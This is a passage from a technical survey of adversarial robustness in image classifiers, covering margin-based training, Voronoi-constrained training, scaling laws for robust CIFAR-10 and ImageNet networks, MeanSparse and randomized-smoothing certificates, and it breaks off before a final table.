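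Wu and Yu regard the average margin as a better guide to robustness than the smallest margin, but neither determines robust accuracy, which depends on how many margins exceed the budget. In the example with 100 points, the final classifier is robust to every change shorter than 1, while the early one fails on the single point. At a budget of 2, the early classifier is still robust on 99% of the points and the final one on none.

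They also added to ordinary training a term that favors a larger average margin in the network's last hidden layer and a penalty that limits how much the network can stretch distances between inputs. On CIFAR-10, this took about as long as ordinary training and gave 50.03% accuracy under PGD with ℓ2 changes of 0.4, compared with 47.00% for adversarial training. The attack may have been weak, because in their tests on digits an ordinary convolutional network kept 87.52% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 2.0, whereas Gilmer and colleagues had found errors of a plain digit network at an average distance of 1.3.

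Larger margins don't reliably go with higher clean accuracy either. In *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, Mouton (2024) ranked networks in eight groups by average margin, estimated with the gradient formula, and by test accuracy. Kendall's rank correlation averaged only 0.24, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely and around 0 means they are unrelated.

### DyART and what its parts contribute

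Moving the boundary away from one image can move it closer to another. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) addresses this conflict with a method called Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), which gives priority to images with small margins. For each correctly classified image with margin R below a threshold γ, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}e^{-\alpha R}$$

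and beyond the threshold it is zero. Training starts with a burn-in period of ordinary training, because the loss ignores misclassified images and an untrained network gets most images wrong. After that, DyART uses FAB, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, to find each image's nearest boundary point. It measures the distance to a smoothed boundary, much as MMA does, but it also uses an explicit formula for the gradient of the margin. MMA follows the loss gradient at the boundary point without dividing by the slope there, so images with a steep loss get more weight than they should.

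A DyART network trained with weight averaging and 10 million synthetic images reached 93.69% clean accuracy and 63.89% robust accuracy at 8/255. Another 2023 network with the same architecture, also trained with synthetic images, reached 92.44% clean accuracy and 67.31% robust accuracy.

Brooks and colleagues took DyART apart by adding its components one at a time to the loss of Elsayed and colleagues. They trained a VGG-16, a fairly small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 without synthetic images or weight averaging. For each version, the table gives the network with the highest accuracy under the cross-entropy attack:

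| Training loss | Clean | Cross-entropy attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based margin estimate | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| With burn-in | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential loss, weight 25 | 85.15% | 26.78% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential loss, weight 1,000 | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| With FAB distances | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| With FAB distances and smoothed boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
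| Full DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

The fourth network has severe gradient masking. It looks far more robust than DyART under the cross-entropy attack, but the full AutoAttack breaks it almost completely.

Brooks and colleagues conclude that burn-in and the exponential loss improve robustness, but only the results under the cross-entropy attack support this. Even under that attack, the exponential shape may not explain the higher score. With their settings, α = 3 and γ = 16/255, an image on the boundary gets only about 1.2 times the weight of an image just below the threshold. Raising the overall weight of the margin loss from 25 to 1,000 probably mattered more, and they did not try such a high weight with the original loss.

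They attribute DyART's success under AutoAttack to its more accurate margin gradient. This is plausible, since measuring the distance more precisely with FAB didn't help by itself, and training also requires an estimate of how a change in the weights will move the boundary. But Brooks and colleagues didn't test the accurate gradient separately from DyART's other parts. They also didn't train the same network with plain PGD, so the experiment doesn't show whether DyART is better than standard adversarial training.

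### Thin data surfaces and Voronoi cells

MMA and DyART derive each image's budget from the network, but it can also be derived from the distances between training images. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) argued that balls of equal size around the training images are a poor choice when the data lie on a low-dimensional surface.

Suppose each class occupies a surface of dimension k in a space of dimension d. The codimension, d − k, is the number of independent directions that lead off the surface. A robust classifier has to be right throughout the tube of points within ε of the surface, but fixed-budget training only covers balls of radius ε around the training points. In high dimensions, most of the tube's volume is close to its outer edge. A point there is almost ε from the surface, so it lies inside a ball only if a training point is very near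 the closest point on the surface.

For a flat two-dimensional sheet, their bound on the share of the tube that the balls cover is

$$\frac{2\pi\varepsilon^2}{d}\cdot\frac{n}{A}$$

where n is the number of training points and A the area of the sheet. With a square grid of training points √2 apart and ε = 1, the balls cover the whole sheet, and the bound is about π/d. This gives 26% of the tube in 12 dimensions and 0.6% in 502.

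A nearest-neighbour classifier needs fewer training points here because it labels the whole tube. If two parallel sheets, one for each class, are a distance of 2 apart, the nearest-neighbour rule correctly labels a point at height ε above one sheet as long as a training point from that sheet lies within 2 − ε of it. A learner that is only guaranteed to be right in balls of radius 1 around its training points needs one within a distance of 1. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that this learner needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many training points, where k is the dimension of the sheets. For 20-dimensional sheets, that is about 1,000 times as many.

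*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) replaces the ball around each training image with its Voronoi cell, the set of points closer to that image than to any other training image. In practice, the method compares distances only with the ten nearest training images from each of the other classes. The attack takes gradient steps and stops when the next step would leave the cell. The trainer doesn't have to choose a budget, because cells are larger where the classes are far apart.

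On two parallel sheets in 502 dimensions, a Voronoi-trained network had an accuracy of 0.92, averaged over a range of attack sizes, compared with 0.87 for ordinary PGD training. PGD training did well even though the balls cover less than 1% of the tube, so the network must have classified points far outside them correctly. The proof assumes nothing about how a network behaves outside the balls, so it can make adversarial training look weaker than it is in practice.

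On handwritten digits, the Voronoi-trained network kept 76.3% accuracy with changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, compared with 2.6% for Mądry and colleagues' network, which had trained only on changes of up to 0.3. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also trained a network with PGD at 0.4. Its accuracy averaged 0.76 over all attack sizes, compared with 0.81 for Voronoi training. On CIFAR-10, both methods averaged 0.29, but Voronoi training was less accurate on clean images and more robust to larger changes. These tests used only a one-step attack and a basic iterative one, so the scores may be too high.

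Voronoi cells seem a poor fit for CIFAR-10. Nearest-neighbour classifiers have poor accuracy on this dataset because the training image nearest to a typical test image has a different label. Many cells therefore contain real images of another class, and a network that gave the same answer throughout each cell would misclassify them.

The shape of the cells also depends on the norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that no single boundary gives the largest margins in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ for two concentric spheres. For the spheres in Gilmer and colleagues' experiment, the best ℓ2 boundary stays 0.15 from the inner sphere, while the best ℓ∞ boundary comes within about 0.033 of the inner sphere in ℓ2 distance.

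### Using the logit gap to flag small margins

Even the most robust networks have small margins on many images, and finding these images by attacking every one is slow. The logit gap is available as soon as the network classifies an image. It doesn't determine the margin in general, but it can rank images correctly by margin. By the gradient formula, the margin is roughly the logit gap divided by the slope, so if the slope is similar around every image, images with smaller logit gaps have smaller margins.

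Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if the two rankings agree. They proved that this property is necessary for a cutoff on the logit gap to separate robust from vulnerable images perfectly at every budget. To test for it, they estimated the ℓ∞ margins of 10,000 test images by running FAB with no limit on the size of the change.

For most of the robust CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks tested, Kendall's correlation between logit gap and margin was between 0.68 and 0.85. At a correlation of 0.75, ranking images by logit gap gives the same order as ranking them by margin for about seven out of eight pairs. A logit-gap cutoff that caught 95% of the vulnerable images at 8/255 wrongly flagged 25% of the robust ones for the larger TRADES network, and between 12% and 33% for the other networks in this group.

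The two exceptions were the MMA and DyART networks, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.43. For each network, the same kind of cutoff wrongly flagged about 83% of the robust images. One possible reason is that training at a fixed distance encourages a similar slope around every image. MMA trains each image at its own boundary point, where the logits are nearly tied whether the margin is large or small, so the slope can vary more from image to image.

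The logit gap is also less reliable against an attacker who knows about the cutoff. FAB's altered images lay almost on the boundary, so their logit gaps were small and the cutoff flagged them too. An attacker with unused budget could push an image farther into the wrong class, where the gap is larger. Ngnawé and colleagues did not test this.

For the MMA and DyART networks, a small additional network learned to predict the margin from the classifier's internal features, using 5,000 training images with estimated margins. This raised the correlation to 0.57 for MMA and 0.62 for DyART. The share of robust images wrongly flagged fell to 51% for MMA and 33% for DyART.

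## A training run on 500 million images: how far scale goes

With only CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the methods described so far reach about 50% robust accuracy at 8/255. The networks that score above 70% use much the same methods, but they are larger and train on millions of extra images, most of them made by image generators.

### Why a robust classifier needs more examples

Learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) for two classes of points in d dimensions, one centred at θ and the other at −θ. The entries of θ are about 1 in size, and each entry of a point has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation proportional to the fourth root of d.

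The learner estimates θ by flipping the sign of every training point from the second class and averaging all the points. It uses this average as the weights of a linear classifier.

Suppose d is 10,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 6. After a single training example, each weight is the true value plus noise about six times as large. Across 10,000 coordinates, though, the signal adds up while the noise mostly cancels. A new point's score in the direction of its true class averages 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 3,650, so the classifier is right on about 99.7% of new points.

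An attacker who can change every entry by 0.25 lowers that score by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights. The noise in the weights raises this sum to about 48,500, so the score drops by about 12,100 and robust accuracy is only 28%. With ten training examples the weights are less noisy, so the attack lowers the score by about 4,300 and the classifier gets nearly every attacked point right.

One example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy in any dimension, but the number needed for 99% robust accuracy grows in proportion to ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, any learning method has an expected robust error of almost one half, which is no better than giving every point the same label.

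A classifier that is both accurate and robust exists here, unlike in Tsipras and colleagues' example. If the weights were exactly θ, the attack would lower a typical score only from 10,000 to 7,500, but the learner doesn't have enough data to find those weights.

The amount of extra data needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. If every feature is +1 or −1, a classifier can round each one to the nearer value, which undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and in Schmidt and colleagues' experiments a rounding step nearly matched the best robustness then known against changes of 0.1 per pixel. Colour photographs can't be rounded this way, and on CIFAR-10 their network fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly.

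### From unlabelled images to generated ones

The extra images don't need human labels. In the Gaussian example, a classifier that has seen one labelled point can label other points with 99.7% accuracy, which is good enough for averaging them. In the same way, an ordinary network can label new photographs for a robust one to train on. Extra unlabelled images also gave Rice and colleagues their best result. Debenedetti and colleagues note that generated images helped too.

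The generators are mostly diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new image step by step. Wang, Pang and colleagues found in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* that more realistic images from a newer diffusion model made the trained networks more robust. Their largest network reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack.

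Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, measured how much the generated images contribute. They trained the same network with different mixtures of real images and 50 million generated ones:

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
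| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The network was a vision transformer, a design that cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate. Transformers overfit small datasets easily, so other designs may gain less from extra data.

Generated images probably help by adding variety, even though a generator trained on CIFAR-10 has learned from the same 50,000 photographs. A network can't memorize attacked versions of images that it rarely sees twice. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues ask whether the generated images resemble the test images so closely that they inflate the scores. If so, part of the gain would disappear on new photographs.

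### A formula for the loss

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues measured the effects of network size, number of images and image quality in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, a convolutional network, with between 6 million and 316 million parameters. Each run used between 5 million and 100 million generated images, nearly all of them only once. They trained every network using TRADES with β = 5 and a ten-step attack.

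The images came from three generators. Stopping one of them after fewer steps gave worse images, so there were seven levels of quality in all. The researchers measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match. FID ranged from 1.65 for the best set to 35.54 for the worst.

They then fitted a formula for the loss on test images:

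$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+q)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+q)^{0.16}$$

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images and q their FID. The first term halves with 18 times as many parameters, and the second halves with 20 times as many images. The last term is the loss that remains however large N and D become. Worse images raise this remaining loss and shrink the second term, so adding more of them helps less.

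Bartoldson and colleagues fitted most of the formula's constants to 40 runs with the best generator, and fitted the two quality exponents to runs with three other image sets. The formula matched the losses for two sets they had left out. It fitted poorly when they included the worst images, so they also built a more complicated formula that covers all seven sets.

A straight line, accuracy = 1.26 − 0.75L, converts the loss into accuracy under 40-step PGD. The operations in the table are the additions and multiplications used in training:

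| Network and training data | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 366 million parameters, 500 million images, FID 1.65 | 0.69 | 74% |
| 10²⁵ operations, FID 1.76 | 0.61 | 80% |
| 10²⁵ operations, FID 0 | 0.53 | 86% |
| No limit on size or data, FID 1.65 | 0.56 | 84% |
| No limit on size or data, FID 0 | 0.48 | 90% |

The first row describes the network that set the record, a WideResNet-94-16. It took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations to train and reached 73.71% under AutoAttack, with 93.68% clean accuracy. AutoAttack usually gives about one point less than the PGD test behind the formula, so the network did slightly better than expected. One reason may be that Bartoldson and colleagues mixed in one real photograph for every seven generated images. (The 500 million images include repeats. About 300 million were distinct.)

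The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between parameters and images. With good images, the two numbers should grow at about the same rate. By that standard, Wang, Pang and colleagues' network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the number of images it was trained on. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same total computation, reached 71.59%, almost a percentage point higher. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7%.

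A network with half the ideal number of parameters needs only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss, and it takes less computation to run.

### The predicted ceiling

The last row of the table shows the ceiling, near 90%. Getting close to it would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with an unlimited supply of perfect images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time would need 3,000 years to do this. By their formula, the best use of that much computation would be to train a network with about 3 trillion parameters on about 45 trillion images.

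These are long extrapolations. The record network is 16 points below the supposed ceiling, and nobody has generated images with an FID of zero. The more complicated formula gives a final loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the ceiling to 87%. The straight line between loss and accuracy also comes only from networks the researchers could train.

The formula also describes only one recipe, WideResNets trained with TRADES against a ten-step attack. A better method could have different constants, so neither 90% nor 10³⁰ is a general limit on robust classification. The figures are still strong evidence against simply enlarging the 2024 recipe, since about 7,000 times the computation would add roughly six points with images of the quality then available.

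### What people saw in the missed images

If the ceiling is real, one possible cause is that some attacked images no longer show their original class. For example, if an attack makes a picture of a horse look like a dog, no classifier should be expected to label it a horse.

AutoAttack fooled the record network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts pictures, labelled all the altered versions. They chose one of the ten classes for each image and marked their confidence as low or high. The three people later labelled the originals.

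On average, the people correctly labelled about 64% of the altered images, and GPT-4 correctly labelled 44%. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers were right, or if one person was right with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Most of the people made the same mistake as the network on 39% of these, and the rest showed no clear object.

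Without the 727 images, the network correctly classifies 7,371 of 9,273, or 79.49%. So more than a quarter of its apparent failures may come from the test rather than the network. The result also weakens the assumption that a change of eight brightness levels can't alter the true class. CIFAR-10 images are blurry and only 32 by 32 pixels, so a slight change in shading can suggest a different animal.

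The exact count of invalid images is less reliable, because only three people labelled the images and they belonged to the team whose argument the study supports. With a larger panel, more images would probably have been confidently recognized by at least one person, so fewer would have been invalid under the same rule.

Some of the images were also hard before they were altered. Judging by the average drop in accuracy between the original and altered versions, the people got more than a tenth of the originals wrong. Their error rate on the originals was therefore about a third of their error rate on the altered versions, or somewhat more.

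Bartoldson and colleagues put average human accuracy at 90.46%, but they assumed that people would correctly label the 7,371 altered images that the network got right, without showing them those images. The changes were also designed to fool the network, and changes designed to confuse people might fool them more often. The 90.46% is therefore not directly comparable with the network's robust accuracy of 73.71%.

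For the same reason, the 79.49% isn't comparable to other networks' ordinary scores. Attacking another network produces different images, some of which may also be invalid, so each network would need its own panel.

The close match between the human figure and the formula's 90% is weaker support for a ceiling than it looks. The human errors include ordinary mistakes, and the best standard networks make very few of those on CIFAR-10. The 727 invalid images are 7.3% of the test set, which would put the limit nearer 93%. (Wider tests of whether networks and people draw the same categories are a separate matter.)

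Attacks during training can also create invalid images. In one example, the ten-step training attack turned a horse into something between a horse and a dog, but the network was still trained to classify it as a horse. Removing such images from training might help, but Bartoldson and colleagues didn't test this.

### A separate count of 320 networks

Debenedetti and colleagues had studied the same question a few months earlier and found even smaller returns. They trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks, varying the size, the loss, the number of attack steps, the activation function, weight averaging and whether the training set included a million generated images. For each level of computation they took the highest AutoAttack accuracy and fitted a curve:

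$$\text{accuracy}\propto(\text{operations})^{0.01}$$

With this exponent, ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by only 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. Electricity use grew almost in proportion to computation.

The curve is a rougher guide than Bartoldson and colleagues' formula. It has no ceiling, so it eventually predicts accuracy above 100%, and it explains only about three quarters of the variation in the best scores. Its exponent is also rounded, which greatly affects long extrapolations. Going from 71% to 90% would take about 20 billion times the computation if the exponent were exactly 0.01, but only about 7 million times if it were 0.015.

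The small exponent probably has a lot to do with how the extra computation was used. Debenedetti and colleagues never used more than a million generated images, so their larger runs mostly had bigger networks, more attack steps or more passes over the same data. By Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, going from 36 million to 266 million parameters, the range in the earlier experiments, adds only about three points, while going from 5 million to 100 million good generated images adds about eight.

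Debenedetti and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they trained a model to predict robust accuracy from the training settings. The use of generated images was among the most important settings, along with the loss and network size. With generated images, network size mattered more and the choice between PGD training and TRADES mattered less.

### MeanSparse and the attacks fitted to it

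In Bunzel's July 2026 count of RobustBench entries, the most robust CIFAR-10 network was still Bartoldson and colleagues' WideResNet-94-16, with *MeanSparse* added, which raises its AutoAttack score to 75.28%. The newest CIFAR-10 entries in the count date from 2024.

MeanSparse changes a network after training and leaves its weights alone. One pass over the training images gives the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel, a set of internal values that respond to the same pattern at different places in an image. A new operator in front of each activation function then changes every value a as follows:

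$$a\;\mapsto\;\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma\\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the values followed a normal distribution and α were 0.2, the operator would replace about 16% of them with the mean. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, who proposed the method, argue that small variations around the mean carry little information about the class but that an attacker can exploit them. Clean accuracy drops slightly, from 93.68% to 93.63%.

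The operator cannot replace adversarial training. On an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, with α = 0.2, it raised accuracy under attack from 49% to 52% at a budget of 1/255. At 4/255, accuracy was almost zero with or without it.

Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the operator masks gradients wherever it replaces a value, and they tried two other kinds of attack on an adversarially trained ResNet-18. One was Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Under it, MeanSparse at α = 0.2 raised accuracy from 57.37% to 60.30%. But Square Attack alone is weak, leaving the original network with eight points more accuracy than gradient attacks do, so this gain is limited evidence of robustness.

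They also designed an attack specifically for MeanSparse. It runs 50 steps of PGD and adds a penalty for changing values that the operator would replace, which steers the search toward changes that the operator lets through. The original network scored 51.56%. With MeanSparse at α = 0.2, it scored 53.89% under ordinary PGD and 53.56% under the new attack, so most of the gain seemed to remain.

This attack doesn't restore the missing gradients, though. It still computes them through the flat part of the operator, and its penalty discourages moving a value out of the flat range, which a successful attack might need to do. The test with a smooth approximation of the operator is more informative because it restores those gradients, and it eliminated MeanSparse's lead on the large CIFAR-10 network. The gains reported for other datasets, such as a rise from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet, need the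 same test before anyone relies on them.

### Vision transformers

Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a large vision transformer that has no unusual operators. They trained it on images from the same diffusion model that Wang, Pang and colleagues used. Its clean accuracy was 95.76%, two points higher than the record WideResNet's. The network isn't in Bunzel's list, where no CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255 has clean accuracy above 95.23%.

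Their results separate the effects of a larger network and longer training. The table counts 50,000 images per epoch, the usual convention in this work:

| Transformer | Images seen, with repeats | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 100 million | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Large | 100 million | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| Base | 300 million | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| Large | 500 million | 95.76% | 74.97% |

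The base transformer scores slightly higher than Wang, Pang and colleagues' largest network with about a third as many parameters. It needed a newer optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) called Lion, which raised its clean accuracy to 94.35%, from 75.06% with the standard optimizer for WideResNets. Lion made almost no difference to a WideResNet, so it doesn't explain the transformer's advantage.

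Wu, Song and colleagues report a 3.9-point improvement over the previous best, but their comparison is with a 2023 network at 71.07%. Their result is 1.3 points above Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71%, with about the same number of training images, counting repeats. It is probably the strongest CIFAR-10 result so far, excluding MeanSparse and the randomized network by Habibi and colleagues (76.63%).

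### ImageNet and a billion captioned pictures

On ImageNet, scale has made a bigger difference. The most robust network in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reached 47.60% under AutoAttack but lost about ten points of clean accuracy. When trained against a single attack step, the largest network in that paper did worse than a medium-sized one under one of AutoAttack's attacks. Training with two steps fixed this. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), Singh, Croce and Hein got a substantial improvement from a small design change, using a few convolutional layers in place of the layer that cuts the image into patches. By 2024, the best leaderboard network without MeanSparse had reached 59.56%.

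Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, then raised robust accuracy to 71.0% at a budget of 4/255, with 83.9% clean accuracy. They trained a vision transformer with a billion parameters on a collection of more than a billion captioned web images. Unlike generated images, these add information that the original dataset doesn't contain.

Full adversarial training on 500 million images would take too much computation, so the run has two stages. The long first stage uses small images and a one-step attack, and a much shorter second stage uses full-sized images and a three-step attack. For the largest network, the first stage processed 5.12 billion images at 84 pixels a side, which have about a seventh as many pixels as the usual 224-pixel images. The second stage, at 224 and 336 pixels, processed only about 45 million.

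Tests with a smaller transformer on ImageNet alone show how the shortcuts affect robust accuracy. Shrinking the first-stage images to 112 pixels cut the computation to a quarter and lowered robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 54.5% to 52.5%. Using three attack steps in the first stage instead of one did not improve robust accuracy. Without the second stage, robust accuracy was only 39.3%.

Captions replace class labels in training. A text encoder with fixed weights, taken from CLIP, a type of model that matches pictures with captions, turns each caption into a vector. The attack alters each picture to push its vector away from its caption's vector, and the image network learns to keep the attacked picture's vector closer to that caption's vector than to the others in the batch. The text encoder's vectors for class names can then serve as the weights of an ordinary classifier.

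The network trained only against ℓ∞ changes, but it also kept 70.4% accuracy for ℓ2 changes of up to 2 and 46.7% for ℓ1 changes of up to 75, where ℓ1 is the sum of the individual changes. Both figures are 13 to 14 points above the previous best for networks with ℓ∞ training. So this network resists changes outside its training budget better than smaller networks did, though its ℓ1 accuracy is still low.

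*Double Visual Defense* (2025) uses adversarial training throughout CLIP-style training. Earlier attempts to make such models robust only fine-tuned a finished model briefly on ImageNet. The attack changes each image so that the model matches it with the wrong caption, and the model learns to match it with the right one despite the change. The aim is to keep CLIP's ability to recognize categories it wasn't specifically trained on.

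Training on generated images now makes ImageNet classifiers about as robust as training on web pictures does. Earlier attempts had brought little improvement, but Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, reached 71.54% under AutoAttack by using more generated images and a larger network. As they scaled up, the training loss began to oscillate and the network overfitted to the attacks, so they also had to change the training procedure. Their score is half a point above the 71.0% of Wang, Li and colleagues. That 71.0% comes from the usual test on 5,000 images and has a sampling error of more than one point either way.

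## Randomized smoothing: a proved radius from voting over noisy copies

The ImageNet scores of around 71% are the share of images on which AutoAttack failed, so a better attack could still lower them. Proving robustness is hard for networks that large because the usual verifiers must track every allowed change through every layer. Randomized smoothing needs no access to the layers. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, have an ordinary network (the base classifier) classify each copy, and return the class with the most votes. They prove that the majority answer stays the same for every input within a certain ℓ2 distance of the image, which depends only on the noise level and how one-sided the vote is.

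### Deriving the radius

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise added to each input number, and let p be the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the winning class. The noisy copies form a Gaussian cloud around the image. An attacker who changes the image by δ moves the whole cloud by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so p can't change much, whatever network is used.

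To find the largest possible change, suppose there are two classes and we know only that the winning class's region contains a share p of the original cloud. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the region of that share that loses the most when the cloud moves consists of the points where the original cloud is densest relative to the moved one. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, the ratio of densities depends only on the position along δ, so the worst region is a half-space with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

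Along that direction, the cloud is an ordinary one-dimensional normal distribution. For the half-space to contain a share p of it, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image. After a move of length r, the boundary is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − r from the centre of the cloud. The winning class keeps its majority as long as this is positive, so the certified radius is

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. The radius falls to 0.64 at p = 0.9 and to 0.13 at p = 0.6.

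With more than two classes, the radius is σ/2 times the difference between Φ⁻¹ of the winner's vote share and Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's. In practice, Cohen and colleagues assume that all the other votes go to the runner-up, which gives the same formula as above.

No larger radius can be proved from p alone, because the base classifier could be the worst-case half-space. For a linear base classifier, smoothing changes no predictions and the formula gives the exact margin. A deep network's boundary is not flat, so the majority answer may hold well beyond the certified radius.

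The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a 224 by 224 colour image has a typical ℓ2 length of 194.

### Sampling and abstention

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
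3. Calculate a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

If the candidate gets 99,000 of the 100,000 votes, the lower bound is about 0.989, and the radius at σ = 0.5 falls from 1.163 to 1.145. With 990 votes out of 1,000, the radius would fall to about 0.99.

Even a unanimous vote proves only a limited radius. If all n copies agree, the lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/n), which gives a radius of 3.8σ for 100,000 copies and only 4.3σ for a million. Certifying a large radius therefore requires heavy noise (a large σ), which makes the images harder to classify.

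Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds with a ResNet-50. At that speed, certifying all 50,000 validation images takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, according to *RRISE* (2026). Predicting a class without a radius took only 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the procedure then abstained on 12% of ImageNet images at σ = 0.25, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies.

An attacker can also make the smoothed classifier abstain. Just inside the certified radius, the winning class may have barely more than half of the votes, which is too close to decide from a sample. The certificate rules out a wrong answer there, apart from a small chance of sampling error, but the user may get no answer.

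*LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on networks with deterministic certificates, argues that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses, and that reducing it takes many more noisy copies. The second point seems overstated, because when the vote is unanimous, doubling the number of copies cuts the chance of error from 0.1% to 0.0001% at the same radius. The thousands of passes through the network needed in the first place are a bigger problem.

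Several papers from 2026 try to reduce these drawbacks. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) uses a locally linear approximation of the network to predict how the noise spreads through it, which makes certification nearly ten times faster.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the certificate with a test that needs only one noisy copy. They use unlabelled images to set how strict the test is, so that on average at most 5% of all inputs are approved even though an attacker has changed the prediction. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, the test approved 56.1% of images, while ordinary smoothing with 1,950 passes certified 70.1%. Both methods used another 50 passes to choose the class. The guarantee is an average over images, so an attacker may still be able to fool the classifier on any particular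 image that the test approves.

### A diffusion model in front of the classifier

Smoothing gives useful radii only if the base classifier recognizes very noisy images, which ordinary training does not include. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. On ImageNet, the smoothed network's clean accuracy was 67% with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1.

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced another solution, which is to train a denoiser and put it in front of an existing classifier. The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier, so the denoiser and classifier together can serve as one. With these custom denoisers, though, certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 was only 33%, below the 49% of noise-trained networks. (Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the method both classifies correctly and certifies at the stated radius.)

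Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, raised this to 71.1% without training anything, using a pretrained diffusion model as the denoiser and a pretrained classifier with 88.6% ordinary accuracy. Because the diffusion model was already trained on many noise levels, they only had to find the level that matches σ, rescale the noisy image accordingly and run the diffusion model once.

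Running the diffusion model once worked better than running its usual long chain of steps. The chain produces sharper pictures, but it adds fresh noise at every step and can add details that belong to another class. A newer sampler that adds no noise avoids part of this problem. On CIFAR-10 images with σ = 1, it raised one classifier's accuracy from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it needs 35 evaluations of the diffusion model per noisy copy instead of one. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also reports that extra random steps make the result more variable. In its experiments, taking five votes instead of one raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy.

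Diffusion models seem to beat the custom denoisers because they learn many noise levels. When Carlini and colleagues trained a diffusion model only on noise with σ = 0.5, a classifier got 60.1% of the denoised CIFAR-10 images right at that level. Training the diffusion model on the standard range of noise levels raised this to 72.3%.

The pretrained classifiers were also trained on more images than earlier ones, but the extra images don't explain most of the gain on CIFAR-10. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 and then fine-tuned on denoised images had 63.8% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, compared with 65.5% for a transformer pretrained on a much larger dataset.

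A single denoising pass still leaves an error in the image, proportional to the difference between the true noise and the model's estimate of it. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, therefore apply adversarial training to the noise. They draw random noise, change it slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss after denoising, and fine-tune the classifier on the result.

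The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, with the clean accuracy of the same smoothed classifier in parentheses:

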